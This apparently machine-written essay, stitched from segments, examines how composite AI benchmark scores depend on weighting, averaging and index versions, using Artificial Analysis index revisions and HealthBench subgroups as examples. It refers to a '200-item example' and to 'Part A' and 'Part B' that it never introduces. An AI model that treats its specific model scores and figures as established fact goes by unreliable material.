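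To remove differences in scale, Hudson compares models in pairs on each benchmark and counts only which one won. This also removes the margin, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how well it separates the best models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, although the average of the three is 0.47. The weights change as new models arrive, so a model's score can change even if no one retests it.

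The choice of average can also change which version looks better. Suppose a change makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast. The arithmetic mean of the two speed ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25, so the new version looks 25% faster. But if the new version is the baseline, the old version's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the old version looks 25% faster. The geometric mean, √(2 × 0.5), is 1 in both directions. For this reason, Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued in 1986 for using the geometric mean to summarise computer benchmarks measured relative to a baseline.

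For ordinary test scores, the geometric mean favours balance. If a system's scores on two parts go from 90 and 10 to 80 and 20, the arithmetic mean stays at 50 while the geometric mean rises from 30 to 40. Rewarding balance is sensible if users need both skills for the same job, but it makes little sense if they use each skill for a separate job. The geometric mean also needs a true zero, which Elo ratings lack, so subtracting 400 instead of 500 from every rating before averaging could change which of two systems ranks higher.

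### A new index and the same model

Artificial Analysis revises its index often. It used nine versions between January and November 2026, and one version in August 2025 lasted a day. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the index was at version 4.1.1. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a launch-day score of 61 for Astra on his blog, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points less than Claude Fable 5.1. Version 4.2 appeared the next day and version 4.3 within the week. Astra scores 53 on version 4.3.

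| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The models hadn't become worse. The company had changed the index in several ways:

- Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase (15%) and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents (10%). It dropped GPQA Diamond, which had saturated.
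- It also gave programs in SciCode, a coding test, 300 seconds to finish instead of 60, because slow but correct programs had been failing.
- Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, and a banking test with AutomationBench-AA (5%), which covers workflows across business software.
- The weights moved. The "General" category, for example, went from 18% to 30%.

If a part counts for 10% of the total, replacing it with a harder one on which a model scores 30 instead of 90 lowers that model's total by 6 points. But if the new parts were harder by the same amount for every model, all four would have lost about the same number of points.

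The gain from Sol to Astra depends on the version of the composite score. It was 0 points on version 4.1.1, 4 points on version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and 6 points on version 4.3. All three figures appeared within a week, and each is correct for the set of parts included in that version.

Smaller revisions also move totals. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated the banking test. Most totals moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Version 4.3 changed how GDP.pdf handles large images, which may be why Astra's score on that test fell from 33.2% on 4 September to 31% on 9 September.

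The company had good reasons for the September revisions, which reduced saturation and the risk of contamination. Version 4.2 doubled the share of the index that comes from private test material, to 40%. The company says it had delayed changes to keep the index stable through several major launches, but decided to act because of the pace of new models.

Comparisons stay valid as long as both models have scores on the same version. NAEP linked its reading tests this way, and Artificial Analysis rescored the leading models for each new version, but many older models don't get a new score. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, recorded the index for 110 models on 2 November. Of these, 87 had a page on the company's site, but only 15 had a total on version 5.0. Raschka stores the two latest versions in separate fields so that nobody subtracts one from the other.

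That mistake would be easy to make. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 in January 2026 with a score of 51. Comparing that score with Astra's 53 in September would suggest that the best models improved by 2 points in eight months. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* then listed Astra at 57 after the move to version 5, though the model itself had not improved.

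### Where Astra's six points came from

Most of the gain can be broken down using the weights of version 4.3 and the results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 9 September. The calculation assumes that the company divided both Elo ratings by 2,000, as it currently does for AA-Briefcase.

| Part | Weight | Change from Sol to Astra | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination | 5% | +41 points | +2.1 |
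| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +19.2 points | +1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | About +90 Elo (+4.5 points) | +0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | +8.5 points | +0.4 |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | +4 points | +0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 10% | About −45 Elo (−2.3 points) | −0.2 |

These contributions add up to 5.6 points. The other four parts make up 35% of the weight but together must contribute very little, unless rounding in the two totals hides up to one more point.

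Two parts with 15% of the weight produced two thirds of the gain. The largest contribution came from hallucination, in which a model gives a false answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Astra's rate was 51%, against 92% for Sol. A model can lower this rate just by declining to answer more often, and accuracy on the same questions rose by only 4 points. The improvement may therefore be mainly in how Astra behaves when it lacks knowledge, which is probably not what a reader would understand by "6 points more intelligent".

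The launch-day result of "no gain" combined a large improvement in one behaviour with losses elsewhere. Version 4.1.1 gave accuracy a weight of 8% and avoiding hallucination 4%, so by the same arithmetic these two parts would have added about 2 points to the total. As the total didn't change, Astra must have lost about 2 points on the other parts combined, give or take a point for rounding.

One part of a composite score can itself be a composite. AA-Briefcase combines checklist results with ratings for analysis and presentation. Astra did better than Sol on the checklist and analysis but worse on presentation. Astra also did worse on GDPval-AA, where it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. It may have stopped too early, although the company doesn't claim this.

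Astra would probably still show a gain on version 4.3 if the parts were weighted differently. Among the parts with published changes, only GDPval-AA fell, and it would need about three quarters of the total weight to cancel the gains in the others. The result depends much more on which parts are included, since version 4.1.1, which uses a different set, showed no gain.

### Equal totals and different strengths

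Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 53 on version 4.3, but Astra leads on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA while Fable leads on AA-Briefcase and SciCode. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* measured how common such differences are by testing 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English items. For each pair of models whose totals were within 5 points of each other, it calculated a "profile gap", the average absolute difference between the two models' category scores.

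| | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Total | 1.24 |
| By subject | 4.70 |
| By skill | 5.02 |
| By cultural focus (general or local) | 4.49 |

Chance accounts for some of the profile gaps, because differences in opposite directions don't cancel when their absolute sizes are averaged. It probably doesn't account for most of them, because there are so many items in so few categories. The labels also contain errors (subject labels are 87% accurate), but such errors tend to mix the categories and make the gaps look smaller.

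The order of the models also depended on the subject. Between science and the category for art and sports, 31 of the 105 possible pairs of models (29.5%) changed order. In another experiment, the researchers drew sets of 1,000 items in four mixtures, two of which copied those in MixEval and Chatbot Arena. A model's average score varied by 3.4 points across the four mixtures in English and by 5.0 in Korean, but the overall ranking stayed mostly the same.

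All these comparisons are between different models. Two versions of one model may have more similar profiles, so that changing the mixture would affect both scores about equally and barely change the gain. The change from Sol to Astra is a reason not to assume this.

A composite score can almost entirely hide the result on a small part of a test. HealthBench is a test of 5,000 conversations about health. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations in it and analysed results on a sample of 500 conversations. Mental health scores differed from overall scores by −3.4 to +4.7 points, depending on the system. These differences are modest, and the sample may be too small to distinguish them from chance.

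The paper's breakdown of the mental health conversations is more worrying. Postpartum depression makes up 26.8% of them (about 89 conversations), suicidal crisis 4.5% (about 15), eating disorders 1.5% (about 5) and psychosis 0.9% (about 3). If each conversation counts equally, a new version whose answers went from perfect to worthless on every psychosis conversation would lose 0.06 points on the whole test. The same collapse on suicidal crisis would lower the score by 0.3 points, less than many gains that developers announce.

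### The case for a single number

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* nonetheless calls aggregate scores "vital for high-level progress tracking", and there are good arguments for them.

Scores on different tests correlate across models, as Zhang and colleagues found even before equal tuning, so a model with a high total will usually do well on a test that isn't in the composite. But this pattern may not hold when a single model is changed. Tall people tend to be heavier than short people, yet someone who gains weight doesn't grow taller. Extra training on coding may raise a model's coding scores without raising its scores on other tests.

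Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose a composite has ten equally weighted parts, and the gain on each has an independent standard error of 3 points. The standard error of the average gain is 3/√10, or 0.95 points. If every part improves by 3 points, none of the ten gains is clear by itself, but the average gain is more than three times its standard error. A composite is therefore well suited to detecting a small improvement spread across many skills.

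A composite score is the wrong measure for a large improvement in one skill. If one of ten parts rises by 10 points and the others don't change, the total rises by only 1 point, which could easily be chance, even though the gain on that part is more than three standard errors. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the tests share. Artificial Analysis used one model to grade three of the tests in version 4.3, so a quirk of that grader could shift all three scores in the same direction.

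The remaining argument for a composite is that decisions need one number. A company has to buy one system, and a developer has to release a new version or keep the old one. If 70% of a company's tasks resemble Part A and 30% resemble Part B, its expected gain is 26 × 0.7 − 6, or 12.2 points, which answers its question more directly than separate scores would. This supports a composite with that company's weights more than it supports one set of weights for everybody. BenchHub ranked Qwen3-30B first of 15 models on a test built for a legal chatbot, but ranked the larger Qwen3-Next-80B first on a general mixture of subjects.

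A weighted average also lets a gain in one part offset a loss in another, which isn't always acceptable. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to accept worse answers about suicide in exchange for better answers about rashes. It could require a minimum score on the suicide questions before considering the total. AutomationBench-AA has a similar but stricter rule within each task. A system that breaks one of the task's prohibitions scores zero on that task, however many objectives it completed.

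Some researchers would derive the weights from the data. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, objects that a simple average treats all items as interchangeable. Item response theory can give more weight to items that reveal more about ability, and Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index does something similar for whole benchmarks. Such weights suit someone who thinks the parts reflect one underlying ability. They are not necessarily the right weights for predicting how many of next month's tasks will succeed, because an item that reveals little about general ability can still resemble a task that comes up every day.

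*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. It found that the more the tasks disagreed, the more the final ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered. The models it studied are now old, but the reason is general. If all parts rank the models in the same order, any set of weights gives that order too, and the composite does little more than reduce noise. Parts that disagree let the composite measure more, but they also make its ranking depend more on its design.

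### What to report beside a total

A reader can check a composite gain if the report also gives the gain on each part with its interval, the weights and scales, and the version of the composite. Raschka's gallery gives some of this information by printing four category scores under each total. Mistral Large 4, for instance, has a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but suit very different uses.

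The intervals matter because some parts of the index have few tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of Astra's 19.2-point gain on it is about 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 31. The gain could therefore contribute from 0.7 to 3.1 points to the index.

The report should also show whether the verdict survives other weights. When the parts share no items, the standard error of the total gain follows from those of the parts:

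SE² of total gain = w₁² × SE₁² + w₂² × SE₂² + … + wₙ² × SEₙ²

In the 200-item example, the paired standard errors are 4.5 points for Part A and 3.7 for Part B.

| Weight on Part A | Gain in total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6.0 | −13.3 to 1.3 |
| 20% | −0.8 | −6.9 to 5.3 |
| 40% | 4.4 | −1.2 to 10.0 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 1.3 to 12.7 |
| 80% | 14.8 | 7.6 to 22.0 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 11.2 to 28.8 |

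The interval at 50% is slightly narrower than the earlier one of 1.0 to 13.0 because this calculation treats the split into two parts of 100 items as fixed. The gain is distinguishable from chance only if Part A has at least about 45% of the weight. No weighting produces clear evidence of a loss, because even the result on Part B alone is consistent with no change. The developer can claim an improvement for users whose work is at least half like Part A, and should tell other users that the test doesn't show whether the system got better or worse for them.

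If every part improves, the total rises under any weights, and a table like this one adds less. With many parts, one or two will seem to rise or fall by chance, so the corrections for multiple comparisons apply here too. The psychosis part of HealthBench has only three conversations, so its interval would be too wide to be useful, and the most informative figure to report is the number of conversations.
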